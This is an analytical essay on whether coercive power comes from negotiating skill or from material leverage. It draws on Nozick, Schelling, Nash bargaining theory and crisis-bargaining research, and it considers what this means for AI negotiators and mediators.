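# Negotiating skill versus material leverage as sources of coercive power

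## What counts as negotiating skill, leverage and coercion

Coercive power is the ability to get other people to act by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse. Writers on bargaining, conflict between states and, more recently, artificial intelligence disagree about where it comes from. Some trace it mainly to skill at reading the other side, making credible commitments and timing demands. Others trace it to what the threatening party controls, such as a pipeline or an army.

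Two hypothetical residents of a dry town illustrate the difference between negotiating skill and leverage. One is a gifted negotiator who has settled strikes and divorces that defeated other mediators. She can usually tell within an hour what each side will accept, but she owns nothing that anyone in town would miss. The other owns the wells and the pumping station. He bargains badly, losing his temper, naming figures too early and misjudging what people want. If he tells the council to rezone his farmland or go without water, the council has to take him seriously, and nothing the negotiator could say would have that effect. Only he could coerce the council today, but it is much less clear whether she has a talent for coercion and merely lacks an occasion to use it.

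People ask whether negotiating skill alone could give an AI coercive power because automated negotiators and mediators have been proposed to help groups and states reach agreements. A system that can work out what each side most fears losing, and when it will give way, produces information a blackmailer would also want, so some people fear that building a mediator also means building a system capable of blackmail. If coercion also requires material leverage, more of the danger comes from what operators connect the system to.

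### Skill, surplus and leverage

Economists describe a negotiation by what each party gets with a deal and without one. In an example from Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000), Aruna will sell her house for £50,000 or more and Mohan will pay up to £70,000, so any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. The £20,000 between their limits is the surplus, which is how much more the two gain in total from a deal than from no deal. What a party gets if the talks fail is its no-deal payoff, and bargaining theorists call the two parties' no-deal payoffs the disagreement point. Negotiation handbooks prefer the term BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Strictly, the BATNA is what a party would do if the talks failed, and the no-deal payoff is the value of doing it. Suppose a second buyer makes Aruna a firm bid of £58,000. Without either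 Aruna or Mohan bargaining any better, her no-deal payoff rises by £8,000 and the surplus she can share with him shrinks to £12,000.

Negotiating skill is the ability to get better settlements than others would from the same starting position. If Aruna is selling a house to Mohan and they are equally impatient, Muthoo expects them to settle near £60,000. If Mohan desperately needs a house and Aruna is in no hurry, the price rises to about £69,000, and an observer who saw only the price might wrongly credit the increase to her skill. A party's bargaining weight, the share of the surplus that it captures, is therefore only a rough measure of its skill, because it also depends on patience and wealth. A union with a large strike fund, for example, can hold out longer than a union without one, however good its officials are.

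Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that the word "skill" is empty if it means only that winners win, and misleading if it suggests that intelligence or talent in debate always helps. He said the same of money and military strength. A man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot, and a sophisticated negotiator may struggle to look as stubborn as a truly stubborn one. I think the definition above avoids this objection only because it compares different people in the same position and leaves open which of their traits help.

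*Negotiation as a Learning Process* describes a view that likens the skilful negotiator to a chess master, someone who makes good moves. It also gives evidence against this view. Economists can often explain most of the variation in wage settlements from market variables alone, which suggests that bargaining skill has little effect on them. There is also more than one kind of skill. Schelling distinguishes the search for adjustments that benefit both sides, as when an insurer pays cash instead of repairing a car, from bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other. The negotiator's record with strikes and divorces may show a talent for finding such adjustments, but threats belong mostly to the second kind of bargaining.

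Means are the control of infrastructure, information, resources or force that lets a party harm another. Leverage is the advantage that means give over a particular target for a particular demand. The water owner's wells give him great leverage over the council but none over the next town, which has its own reservoir. Even the council would truck in water before it granted him something outrageous. People also use "leverage" for the benefits a party can offer, but the dispute here is about harm.

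The house sale shows how leverage enters a bargain. Suppose Mohan could and would flood Aruna's cellar unless she sold to him, and the flood would reduce the house's value to her by £15,000, to £35,000. Selling for £40,000, a price she would have rejected before, is now better for her than refusing. Mohan has improved his position by lowering her no-deal payoff, not by arguing more cleverly.

### Threats, offers and baselines

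Coercion is getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off than a stated baseline if they refuse. The coercer makes the threat and the target receives it. Most modern discussion starts from the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on the subject. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarises his conditions, P coerces Q out of doing something when

- P aims to keep Q from doing it and tells Q that, if Q does it, P will bring about a consequence that makes it less attractive than not doing it;
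- Q finds this credible;
- Q refrains, and does so partly to make that consequence less likely.

Threats and offers have the same conditional form. A robber proposes to hurt a passer-by unless she hands over her wallet, and a salesman proposes to withhold a holiday unless the customer pays. Nozick distinguishes them by comparing the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". People who keep their wallets normally come to no harm, so the robber is making a threat. The salesman is making an offer, because customers normally get no holiday if they don't pay.

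"Expected" can mean what one would predict or what one may morally demand, and Nozick devised a case in which the two differ. A slave owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip one beating if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes it a threat. Other philosophers objected that if preferences always decided the matter, an electricity company that cuts off customers who do not pay would be coercing them, since they would rather have the power free. Alan Wertheimer instead asks whether the proposer would leave the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, and whether the recipient has any reasonable choice but to give in. This test fits the slave's case but is harder to reconcile with lawful coercion.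 Kiener, in *Coercion*, reports the opposing view that a police officer's "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces just as a robber's threat does.

The water owner relies on control of the same supply for all of these proposals, but not all of them are threats. When he cuts off a household that has not paid its bill, he is doing ordinary business. When he raises his rates a little, he is probably like the merchant in Harry Frankfurt's objection to Nozick, which is recounted in a course handout, *Coercion* (2026). The merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than before, but he is only making a poorer offer. When the water owner proposes to cut off a town that has paid its bills unless the council rezones his land, he is threatening the town on either reading of the baseline.

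Under Nozick's conditions, Q must find the threat credible, but P need not be able to carry it out, so a successful bluff counts as coercion. The Stanford entry contrasts this with an older tradition, running through Aquinas, Hobbes and Kant, that tied coercion to the kind of power states have. Scott Anderson, in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, calls accounts like Nozick's "coercee-focused" because they explain coercion by the change in the target's situation. Anderson's own account, as Kiener describes it, requires the coercer to use a significant difference in power. Someone who starts from Nozick will naturally treat coercion as a matter of skill, while someone who starts from Anderson will look for the coercer's means. Neither definition should settle whether people without means can make others yield, because that is an empirical question.

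### Force, persuasion and deception

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling described the difference between brute force and coercion as one "between taking what you want and making someone give it to you". Brute force overcomes an opponent's strength, and it works as well on weeds and floods as on armies. Coercion relies on the power to hurt, which works only on someone who has something to lose and can still choose. A tank can push through a crossroads whatever other drivers want, but an ordinary motorist has to rely on the other driver's fear of a collision, which doesn't help if the other vehicle has no driver.

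A coercer therefore has to communicate. He needs to know what the target values and fears, and the target needs to know what he wants. The target must also believe that refusal will bring the harm (credibility) and that compliance will prevent it (assurance). Schelling notes that the prospect of certain death may stun a target but gives him no choice. Both sides of the dispute can cite this chapter. Schelling calls the power to hurt a form of bargaining power, which suits those who stress skill, but the coercer must still be able to hurt the target.

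Persuasion involves no threat of a penalty. If the negotiator convinces the council that rezoning would bring in more tax, she has only changed its mind about the merits. The Stanford entry also excludes emotional manipulation and wheedling from coercion. Kiener mentions scholars who would extend the term "coercion" to some nudges, such as mirrors in shopping trolleys that make overweight shoppers ashamed, but a definition that wide would make it unclear what the dispute is about. Evidence that a person or a machine persuades well therefore doesn't show that it can coerce.

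Deception is distinct from coercion, since a seller can invent a rival bid without threatening anyone and a coercer can tell the truth. A bluff combines the two, because it is a threat that the coercer cannot or will not carry out. Schelling's essay on bargaining separates lying about facts from a tactical kind of fooling. A buyer who would pay twenty, and whose seller knows it, may announce that he will not go above sixteen. If the seller gives in, it is hard to say whether the buyer fooled him or convinced him of something true. Similarly, a man who falsely claims to own the wells is lying about his means, but the real owner who swears he will shut them off may not know whether he would.

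### General and specific ability

Philosophers distinguish between general and specific abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player who stands at the service line with a racquet and ball, and so has both the general and the specific ability to serve. Miles from any court and without a racquet, the same player still knows how to serve but can't do it, and so has only the general ability.

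Pavese (2026), in *Skill*, counts skills as general abilities. An injured footballer keeps his skill while he cannot use it. A small child whom an adult lifts up to the basket can sink the ball but has no skill at basketball. The water owner is rather like that child, since he can coerce this council today because of the position he happens to be in. The negotiator may be like the pianist. Someone can be skilled at coercion without being able to coerce this target today, and vice versa.

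The comparison between the negotiator and the pianist rests on two assumptions. The first is that the negotiator has practised coercion, as the pianist has practised the piano. Pavese holds that a skill is always a skill at some particular task, so years of settling strikes count as practice in coercion only if making threats is the same task, or close to it. The second is that the negotiator has a general ability to coerce, which for Pavese requires that she would succeed, when she tried, in most situations at least as normal as the one in question. Pianos are common, but most people could never cut off a town's water. If a normal situation for coercion is one in which the coercer has something to threaten with, the negotiator may well meet this condition, but if it is ordinary life, she would nearly always fail to coerce anyone.

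Some argue that a good negotiator reads the other side, commits credibly and times her demands well, and that a successful threat takes the same abilities. They conclude that skill at negotiation is skill at coercion, even in someone who never threatens anybody. Their opponents reply that a threat works only by making its target expect a loss, which somebody must be able to impose. Understanding people is not enough to give anyone a well or an army, so they conclude that negotiating skill alone is not coercive power.

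Taken literally, these claims are compatible, since one concerns a general ability and the other a specific one. But they conflict on whether the general ability is dangerous by itself. It would be if a skilled negotiator could bluff without the means to carry out her threats, or could acquire those means by bargaining.

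## The case that skill at bargaining is also skill at coercion

The argument runs as follows:

1. Getting good settlements takes certain abilities, such as reading the other side, winning its belief and judging how much to ask for.
2. Making threats that succeed takes the same abilities.
3. So anyone who is skilled at getting settlements is also skilled at coercion.

Few people would deny that negotiators need these abilities, but making threats may require others as well. Surgeons and pickpockets both need steady hands, but it doesn't follow that surgeons can pick pockets. The argument works only if the negotiator's abilities make up all, or nearly all, of the skill that making threats requires. That could be true even if a coercer also needs something to threaten with.

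### When a target gives in

Let H be the harm that the coercer threatens, as the target values it, and D what complying would cost the target. Let q be the chance, in the target's eyes, that the harm will follow a refusal, and r the chance that it will come even if the target complies. A target that refuses expects to lose q × H. A target that complies loses D for certain and expects to lose r × H on top. It therefore does better to comply when

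(q − r) × H > D.

A credible threat means a high q, the probability that the target will be harmed if it refuses, and a good assurance means a low r, the probability that it will be harmed if it complies. The target has to weigh the gap between these probabilities. If it is sure to suffer either way, it has no reason to comply, however terrible the harm.

Suppose the water owner tells the council to rezone all his farmland or lose its supply for a month. A month without his water would cost the town £2 million in tankers and closed businesses, and the rezoning would cost it £1 million in roads and drains. The council sees only a 60% chance that he would carry out the threat, because he would lose a month's income and face a lawsuit. It also sees a 20% chance that he would cut off the water even after a rezoning, since he has a temper and has made further demands after getting his way before.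 Rezoning would therefore reduce the chance of a cutoff by 40 percentage points, which would save the town an expected £800,000. The council refuses because the rezoning would cost more than that.

Now suppose he hires the gifted negotiator. She can make his threat work in either of two ways, and neither changes the £2 million of harm he could do. She discovers that he only wants to build along the main road, and that rezoning those fields alone would cost the town £600,000, so he could ask for just those fields. Alternatively, she keeps the full demand but has him sign a ten-year supply contract, with a ruinous penalty for breach, which takes effect on the day the council rezones. The council's estimate of r then falls to 5% and the gap widens to 55%. The council now faces an expected £1.1 million of harm against a cost of £1 million, so it gives in.

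On his own, he might have smashed a pump in front of the councillors to show that he meant it. If that raised q to 80% but also convinced them there was a 50% chance he would wreck the rest whatever they did, the gap would have shrunk to 30 percentage points and his threat would have been weaker.

The negotiator's abilities mainly affect q, r and D. They can also raise H a little without adding to anyone's means, because closing the same valve hurts more in August than in a wet November, and a negotiator who reads people well can tell which month the town fears most. But if the town expected no harm from him at all, it would not yield, whatever the values of q and r. Skill multiplies the harm the town expects, and that expectation must come from real wells or, when the coercer is bluffing, from a false belief in them.

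### Reading the target and choosing the demand

A divorce mediator who learns that the husband would give up almost anything except the house can propose that he keep it and give way on the pension. An extortionist who knew the same thing would threaten the house. For this reason Biddle, in *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military officers, says that coercion depends heavily on intelligence. The coercer has to know what the target fears and how much pain it will bear to get what it wants. Biddle attributes several American failures, including the one in North Vietnam in the 1960s, to planners who thought the stakes were limited when the other side did not.

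Bargainers and coercers both deal with people who exaggerate their resolve, such as a buyer who says £60,000 is his final offer or a threatened government that says it will never give way. In the autumn of 1939 Stalin wanted territory from Finland to protect Leningrad, and his negotiators spent months trying to find out how much the Finns would concede. At one point they kept pointing to a map and asking whether Finland would give up this island. The Finns saw what they were doing and refused to cooperate. Stalin stuck to most of his demands, and the war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers.

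Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* argues that coercive diplomacy is like haggling over a used car, but with the threat of force behind it. In the model, a coercer demands a share of something worth 1 that the target owns. If the target refuses, they fight. Either side could win the whole, and both suffer losses from fighting, whoever wins. The coercer's best demand is the most the target would give up to avoid a fight, which equals the coercer's chance of winning plus the target's losses from war. If the coercer knows both figures, it demands exactly that much and the target always agrees. Threats fail in the model only because the coercer cannot tell what kind of target it faces.

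A coercer that reads its target better can gain more with the same army, as a simple example shows. Suppose the two sides dispute a prize worth 1, and each has an even chance of winning a war. Win or lose, the coercer would lose 0.1 by fighting, a tough target would lose 0.1, and a weak target would lose 0.3. A tough target would therefore give up at most 0.6 to avoid war, and a weak one at most 0.8. The coercer thinks there is a 40% chance that its target is tough. If it demands 0.6, it gets 0.6 for certain. If it demands 0.8, it gets 0.8 from a weak target and a war worth 0.4 to itself from a tough one, for an average of 0.64. It does better on average with the larger demand, but accepts a 40% chance of war. If it could tell the two kinds of target apart, it would demand 0.6 from a tough target and 0.8 from a weak one, averaging 0.72 without ever fighting.

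This is about as clear a case for the skill argument as theory provides, although both acceptable demands, 0.6 and 0.8, depend on the coercer's military strength. A coercer that reads the target well can get the full concession that its strength makes possible.

A negotiator making a demand has to choose its terms and deadline as well as its size. In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which keeps a target from starting something, from "compellence", which makes it do something. Deterrence is often simple to communicate, since a minefield shows where the forbidden ground begins. Compellence takes more explaining. A target told to "go back" needs to know how far, and without a deadline it can put off complying indefinitely. If the deadline is too short, the target can't comply even if it wants to. The deadline also has to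 fall before the threatened punishment, so it would be useless to threaten to bomb Cuba next Thursday unless the Russians are out by next month. People who draft contracts face the same difficulty when they set a completion date, and a negotiator who knows how long things take in the other side's organisation has an advantage in both contract drafting and compellence.

### Commitment

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation, uses game theory to describe a weakness of threats made only once. Carrying out the threat after the target has refused leaves the coercer worse off, so a target that thinks ahead will expect the coercer to back down and will refuse. The coercer can overcome this problem by dealing with the target repeatedly and building a record of doing what it says. It can also remove its own option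 to back down, or attach a penalty to backing down.

Promises, like threats, are hard to believe when the person making them would gain nothing by carrying them out. A customer who already has the goods gains nothing more by paying for them, so merchants ask for deposits and write penalties into contracts. Someone who knows how to arrange such terms can make a promise believable, and can use the same knowledge to make a threat believable.

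Schelling's best-known illustration is a soldier who burns the bridge behind him. While the bridge stands, the enemy may keep advancing in the hope that he will run. Once it is gone, he can only fight, and the enemy has to decide whether to attack. Schelling borrows a phrase from accident law to say that the soldier has left the other side the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision. Chiang Kai-shek did something similar when he moved many of his best troops to the island of Quemoy. They could hardly have evacuated under fire, so an attack would have forced them to fight and would probably have forced the United States to help them.

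Some threats are so destructive that nobody would carry them out on purpose. A coercer can still create a risk that events will get out of hand, which Schelling elsewhere called a threat that leaves something to chance. In October 1962 Kennedy announced that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any nation in the western hemisphere with a full retaliatory response against the Soviet Union. This probably contradicted his own policy of proportionate response. Schelling thought the announcement alone must have made all-out war somewhat more likely if a single missile went off. Even a promise of moderation, he added, could not have removed the danger, because no government can guarantee how it will behave in a crisis. Such a threat can work even when the chance of harm is small, because the harm would be enormous. If the harm would be a thousand times as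 bad as complying, the target has reason to comply once refusing raises the chance of harm by slightly more than one in a thousand. Unions and employers who let talks run up to a strike deadline do the same on a smaller scale, since neither wants a stoppage and each hour makes one more likely.

If two parties each commit to carrying out a threat unless the other gives up a whole prize, both may have to carry out their threats, a disaster neither wanted. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda suggests that each instead commit to carrying out its threat only if the other refuses a particular split, chosen so that both get more than they could expect from the contest. This works only if both arrive at the same split, and it may fail if they use different rules for dividing the prize or estimate each other's payoffs differently. A good mediator knows what division two hostile parties will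 both accept, and here that knowledge would make a threat safer to issue.

Schelling also discusses a passage from Joseph Conrad's *The Secret Agent* that fits the skill argument. A chemist who supplies explosives to anarchists carries a bomb in his jacket, keeps his hand on the detonator, and walks freely past the London police. He explains that the means to make himself deadly are "absolutely nothing in the way of protection", and that he is safe because the police believe he would use them.

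The chemist, though, credits his character for this and does not claim to be clever. Schelling comments that Americans, who lack the character of fanatics, "have to substitute brains and skill for obstinacy or insanity". Plain obstinacy can take the place of skill, as with the man on the porch. Some ways of committing also require more than wit. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that a state which mobilises its army spends money it will not get back and also ties its own hands, but it can only do this if it has an army.

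### Assurance and a way out

The target of a threat may refuse even an acceptable demand if it suspects that more demands will follow. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that scholars have neglected this problem and treated coercion as a matter of credible threats alone. If that were right, the United States should coerce weaker states easily, but it often fails. Part of their explanation is that power makes a state's threats more credible but its assurances less credible. A state that would probably win a war is more willing to threaten one, but it is also more willing to come back with another demand. They cite the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Saddam Hussein had little reason to comply if he expected the Americans to remove him anyway. Before dismantling Libya's nuclear programme, Gaddafi repeatedly sought and received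 assurances that the United States would not press for regime change, although it arguably broke them by intervening in 2011.

Cebul and his co-authors tested the idea in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who imagined that they were advising their government in a crisis in 2025. In the story, China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over islands that Japan administers, and threatens to put pressure on American forces in the East China Sea if it refuses. Versions of the story differed in which of the two countries had military superiority in the region, and in whether China had kept an earlier territorial bargain with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for further concessions. Respondents then judged how likely China was to contest the American presence if the United States refused (q) and if it gave way (r).

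On a five-point scale, Chinese superiority raised belief in the threat by about 0.40 and lowered belief in the assurance by about 0.18. A record of restraint raised belief in the assurance by about 0.34, had no detectable effect on belief in the threat, and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. Power helped the coercer on balance in this experiment because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. Cebul and colleagues note that the typical respondent thought China only as likely as not to act, which left room for the threat to become more credible. Against a target that already believed the threat, extra power might mostly add to the fear of further demands.

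The respondents were members of the public reading about one invented crisis, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to governments. The experiment is also stronger evidence that assurance matters than that skill supplies it. A record of restraint takes years of keeping bargains, so a negotiator cannot create one during a crisis. Negotiators can help build one beforehand, as Bismarck did by declining to annex Austrian territory after defeating Austria and by binding Germany to a series of treaties, which calmed its neighbours for a time.

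It is less clear why fear of further demands makes targets refuse. In Sechser's account, a weak target refuses so that it will seem tough and face milder demands later. With the numbers used above, a weak target that would give up 0.8 in a single encounter gives up no more than 0.7 if it expects a later dispute worth half as much. Cebul and his co-authors think the target refuses because it expects intolerable demands whatever it does, so it might as well keep what it has. Both accounts imply that a coercer would do better if it could convincingly rule out a second demand.

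Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, describes a tension between threats and assurances, the "assurance dilemma", in which making a threat more credible can make the promise of restraint less credible. The dilemma is more serious in some disputes than in others. Kydd and McManus, in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, conclude from a formal model that threats are useful in most disputes because they can win a better deal within the range that both sides prefer to war. Assurances are necessary only when war would occur without them.

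Targets also care how giving in will look. A state that gives in to a deterrent threat can say it never meant to attack, but one that gives in to a compellent threat does so visibly. Biddle reports Alexander Downes's finding that coercers tend to underestimate how much targets care about their reputations and so offer them too little compensation. Negotiators routinely deal with this problem, for example by letting a union announce a concession that the employer had already decided to make. Humiliation is part of D in the compliance condition, so a negotiator who finds wording that spares the target humiliation lowers D without changing the substance of the demand. Schelling gives a military parallel from Xenophon, who attacked a hill from only some sides so that its occupants could flee.

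### Dual-use abilities in AI research

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which proposes research on helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare, makes a related claim. Its chapter on possible downsides warns that many abilities useful for cooperation may also be useful for coercion, including by force. An agent that understands others can see their vulnerabilities as well as their needs. To communicate with partners whose interests partly conflict with its own, an agent must learn to send messages they believe and to recognise deception in theirs, and both abilities also help a coercer. The ability to make commitments makes threats credible as well as promises.

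A system may learn to coerce as a by-product of learning to cooperate. For example, competition between groups may be a good way to teach agents to cooperate, but it may be hard to train them this way without also teaching them to coerce. Cooperation itself often depends on punishment. People who sign a contract accept a penalty if they break it, and the penalty is part of what makes the contract worth signing. Skill at making such agreements therefore includes skill at designing threats.

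*Back-fire Risks*, a unit of an online course from the Cooperative AI Foundation, makes the broader claim that essentially all abilities that give influence over others are dual-use. Its examples include making credible commitments, reasoning about other minds, punishing, and "opponent shaping", which means influencing how another agent learns. The unit reports no experiments of its own to support this general warning.

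Both claims are weaker than the claim that skill is enough for coercion. Dafoe and his co-authors write only that abilities "may" be useful for coercion. They do not say that a system able to find agreements could therefore extract concessions by threat, whatever it controlled. Nor do they think that more skill must mean more successful coercion overall. If everyone gets better at making and resisting threats, they argue, the gains tend to cancel, much as chess training given to both players gives neither an advantage, whereas gains in cooperation add up. Their argument requires the new skill to be widely spread, and it offers little reassurance to someone who faces a much more skilful opponent alone. But it does show that an ability such as detecting bluffs helps targets at least as much as it helps coercers, a point often missing from the skill argument.

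### Abilities that may not carry over

The premise that threats and settlements take the same abilities looks weakest for the search for joint gains, which seldom calls for a threat. Part of this ability carries over to making threats. In the water example, the negotiator found a demand that was worth nearly as much to her client and cost the council much less, which is what she would look for in an honest deal. But she usually finds such options because people tell her what they want, and people who expect a threat hide what they value, as the Finns did when the Soviet negotiators brought out the map. A mediator who learns mostly from confidences may therefore stop receiving them soon after she first uses one against someone.

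Dafoe and his co-authors tentatively suggest some abilities and arrangements that may favour cooperation over coercion. One is skill at "cheap talk", communication that uses no resources and binds nobody, which they think plausibly favours cooperation because an agent can ignore a channel that does not benefit it. Others help people reveal the truth, such as trusted mediators and reputation systems. They also ask whether contracts among several parties favour cooperation more than one party's commitments do. There is some reason to think so, since a contract needs the consent of everyone it binds, while a threat does not need the target's consent.

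Personal dispositions are harder to classify. Warmth makes people more willing to talk to a negotiator and to trust her. This would help her coerce a target, because it would more readily believe that she would leave it alone once it complied. But the target might also doubt that she would hurt anyone at all. If her warmth lowers q as much as r, the gap between them stays the same and she gains nothing. The survey about China suggests that q and r need not fall together, since a record of restraint reassured respondents without making the threat less believable. But a state can keep its bargains and still be ruthless towards anyone who refuses them, which is not what people usually mean by warmth.

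So the argument applies better to some negotiators than to others. A divorce mediator has practised reading people and drafting terms, but perhaps never threatening anyone, and she depends on trust that threats would destroy. A union official may have spent twenty years deciding when to call a strike, how much to ask for and how to let the employer back down with dignity, which is much closer to practising coercion.

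## The case that coercion needs the means to impose costs

An experienced union official would have little to threaten an employer with if all his members resigned. He would still notice when the employer was exaggerating and know how to word a concession, but the employer would lose nothing by turning him down. People who hold that coercion needs means can therefore accept that settling disputes and making threats take the same abilities, without giving up their view. Bargaining theory makes their point more precise because it has separate terms for how well a party bargains and what each party would have without a deal.

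### Bargaining weight and no-deal payoffs

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash asked how two rational people would divide the gains from an agreement. He set four conditions for the answer. The parties leave no gains unclaimed, and parties in identical positions get the same. The answer does not change if an outcome they would not have chosen is removed, or if either party's satisfaction is measured in different units. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their no-deal payoffs. If they are dividing money, they split the surplus equally.

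The equal split depends on treating the parties alike, which Nash justified by assuming that they were equally skilled at bargaining. Economists who want to study unequal bargainers drop that assumption and give the first party a weight of α and the second a weight of 1 − α. In the generalised solution, as the online textbook chapter *Bargaining Theory* states it, the parties maximise

(u₁ − d₁)^α × (u₂ − d₂)^(1 − α)

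where u₁ and u₂ are their payoffs from the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their no-deal payoffs. Moving a pound from the second party to the first raises the first factor by a proportion α / (u₁ − d₁) and lowers the second by (1 − α) / (u₂ − d₂). At the maximum these proportions are equal, so the parties' gains stand in the ratio of their weights. When they have a fixed total to divide, this gives

payoff = no-deal payoff + bargaining weight × surplus.

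In this equation, skill affects the weight, and means affect the no-deal payoffs. The weight can't exceed 1, because either party would refuse a deal that left it worse off than with no deal. Even a party that captured the whole surplus would leave the other with its no-deal payoff.

In the house sale, Mohan would get Aruna's house for £50,000 if he had a weight of 1. If he had average skill, he would pay £60,000 without a threat, but about £52,500 if he threatened to flood her cellar and the flooding cost him nothing. So where two people have something to trade, a highly skilled bargainer may do better than someone of average skill who makes threats. But however skilled Mohan was, he could not get the house for less than £50,000 without the threat, whereas combining it with a weight of 1 could bring the price down to £35,000.

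### An illustration without trade

Trade complicates the comparison, so this example, with invented numbers, leaves it out. A and B each hold 30 and have nothing to exchange. Each keeps 30 if they reach no agreement, and a deal would still leave them with 60 in total, so the surplus is 0. A's payoff is 30 plus its weight times 0, which is 30 however well A negotiates.

Now A acquires the ability to destroy everything B holds, at a cost of 10 to itself. If the talks fail and A attacks, A will have 20 and B will have 0. An agreement that avoids the attack preserves the full 60, so the surplus is 40. How they divide it depends on A's weight:

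| A's weight | A's payoff without means | A's payoff with means | B's payoff with means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 24 | 36 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 56 | 4 |

At equal weights, A gets 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40, so B pays 10 to be left alone. If A's weight is 0.9, A gets 56 and B keeps 4. If A's weight is below 0.25, A ends up with less than the 30 it started with.

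The pattern is easier to see with symbols. Let h be the harm that A can do to B and c what doing it would cost A. A's payoff is then

30 + weight × h − (1 − weight) × c.

A gains an amount equal to part of the harm it could do, in proportion to its own weight. It loses part of the cost of attacking, in proportion to B's weight, because B can exploit A's wish to avoid that cost. If A can do no harm, h and c are both zero and skill makes no difference. With the weapon, each extra 0.1 of weight is worth 4 to A. Skill and the means to do harm therefore each make the other more valuable.

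In the illustration, acquiring the weapon takes an average bargainer from 30 units to 40, and going from average to outstanding adds another 16. It therefore doesn't show that means matter more than skill once a party has both. But a bargainer can't gain those 16 units without the weapon, and the first 10 require no special talent.

A can lose by having a weapon when A has already threatened to use it and cannot take the threat back. Without that commitment, A could leave the weapon alone. With a weight of 0.1, A pays B 6 to avoid carrying out an attack that would have cost A 10. A man who has publicly sworn to bring a ruinous lawsuit, and then pays the other side to let him drop it, is in roughly this position.

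A gains only if its bargaining weight is above c / (h + c), where c is the harm A would suffer by carrying out the threat and h is the harm to the target. If the two harms are equal, A must be a better-than-average bargainer to gain. But even a poor bargainer can gain from a threat that would do great harm to the target and almost none to the coercer, which supports the case for means. The man with the wells might be in this position if he had no income to lose by shutting them.

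B may also be able to impose costs. Suppose that B, once ruined, could destroy A's remaining 20 at no cost to itself. The no-deal payoffs are then 0 and 0, and the surplus is 60. Equally skilled bargainers again get 30 each, so B's threat offsets A's. But if A has a bargaining weight of 0.9, it gets 54, compared with 30 if neither side could ruin the other. When both sides can ruin each other, they bargain over everything they own, and a difference in skill that had no effect without these threats determines how they divide it.

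### Choosing what to threaten

The illustration gave A a threat but didn't explain why A would choose it. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his earlier theory to situations where the parties choose their threats. Kalai and Kalai's *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011) quotes John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's distinction between fixed and variable threats. Threats are fixed if the situation determines what each party gets without a deal, as when a buyer and a seller who can't agree go home. They are variable if each party can choose among several ways of retaliating and commit to one.

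*Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026), a paper on how to predict play in games, describes the order of moves in Nash's model. Each party chooses a threat, learns the other's threat, and then demands a payoff. If the demands are compatible, both parties get what they asked for; otherwise, both carry out their threats.

Many pairs of demands are stable in the second stage, because when two demands exactly use up what is available, neither party wants to ask for more, which would prevent a deal, or for less, which would reduce its own share. Nash chose among these pairs by making the boundary between compatible and incompatible demands slightly uncertain and working out what happened as that uncertainty shrank to zero. The result was the division he had derived in 1950, now measured from the payoffs that the threats would produce.

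The parties can foresee this division, so they choose threats for their effect on it. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which applies the same idea to cooperation between distant agents, describes their choices as an equilibrium in which neither party could get a better settlement by switching threats. Nash proved that the no-deal payoffs in this equilibrium are unique. In the illustration, A is willing to threaten an action that would make it lose 10, because B would lose 30. If A's weight were below 0.25, it would do better to make no threat.

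For parties who can pay each other in money, Kalai and Kalai give a formula that separates cooperation from conflict. Each party gets half of the largest total they could produce together. The weaker party then pays the stronger one half of the lead that the stronger could secure in a contest where each cares only about finishing ahead of the other. In the illustration, half of the largest total is 30. A would attack in the contest and finish 20 ahead, so B pays A 10 and A ends with 40.

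In their own example, which involves no weapon, one player can either do nothing, which leaves both with nothing, or give up $1 so that the other gains $3. Under the formula, the first player gives up the $1 and receives $2 in return, which leaves each with $1. The first player earns a share of the gain because it can withhold help, but neither of its actions could put it ahead in the contest or push the other player below zero. Someone who can only refuse to cooperate is in this position.

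Nash's bargaining solution assumes that the parties are equally skilled, so only their available threats can make one stronger than the other. This fits the view that coercion needs the means to impose costs, but it can't show that skill is unimportant, because skill doesn't vary in the model.

### Force and the worker's alternatives

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, model slavery, serfdom and other forced labour. They argue that for most of history employers obtained most of their labour by force or the threat of it. Economists usually assume instead that workers are free to refuse a job. The paper cites an International Labour Organization estimate of more than 12.3 million forced labourers in the modern world.

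In the model, an employer buys a quantity g of "guns" and offers a contract that specifies pay for success and punishment for failure. "Guns" include weapons, guards, confiscated identity papers, friendly courts and hired strikebreakers. The worker can accept the contract or run away. Running away gives the worker ū, the value of the life available elsewhere, minus g, the harm the employer inflicts before the escape. A worker who accepts then decides how hard to work.

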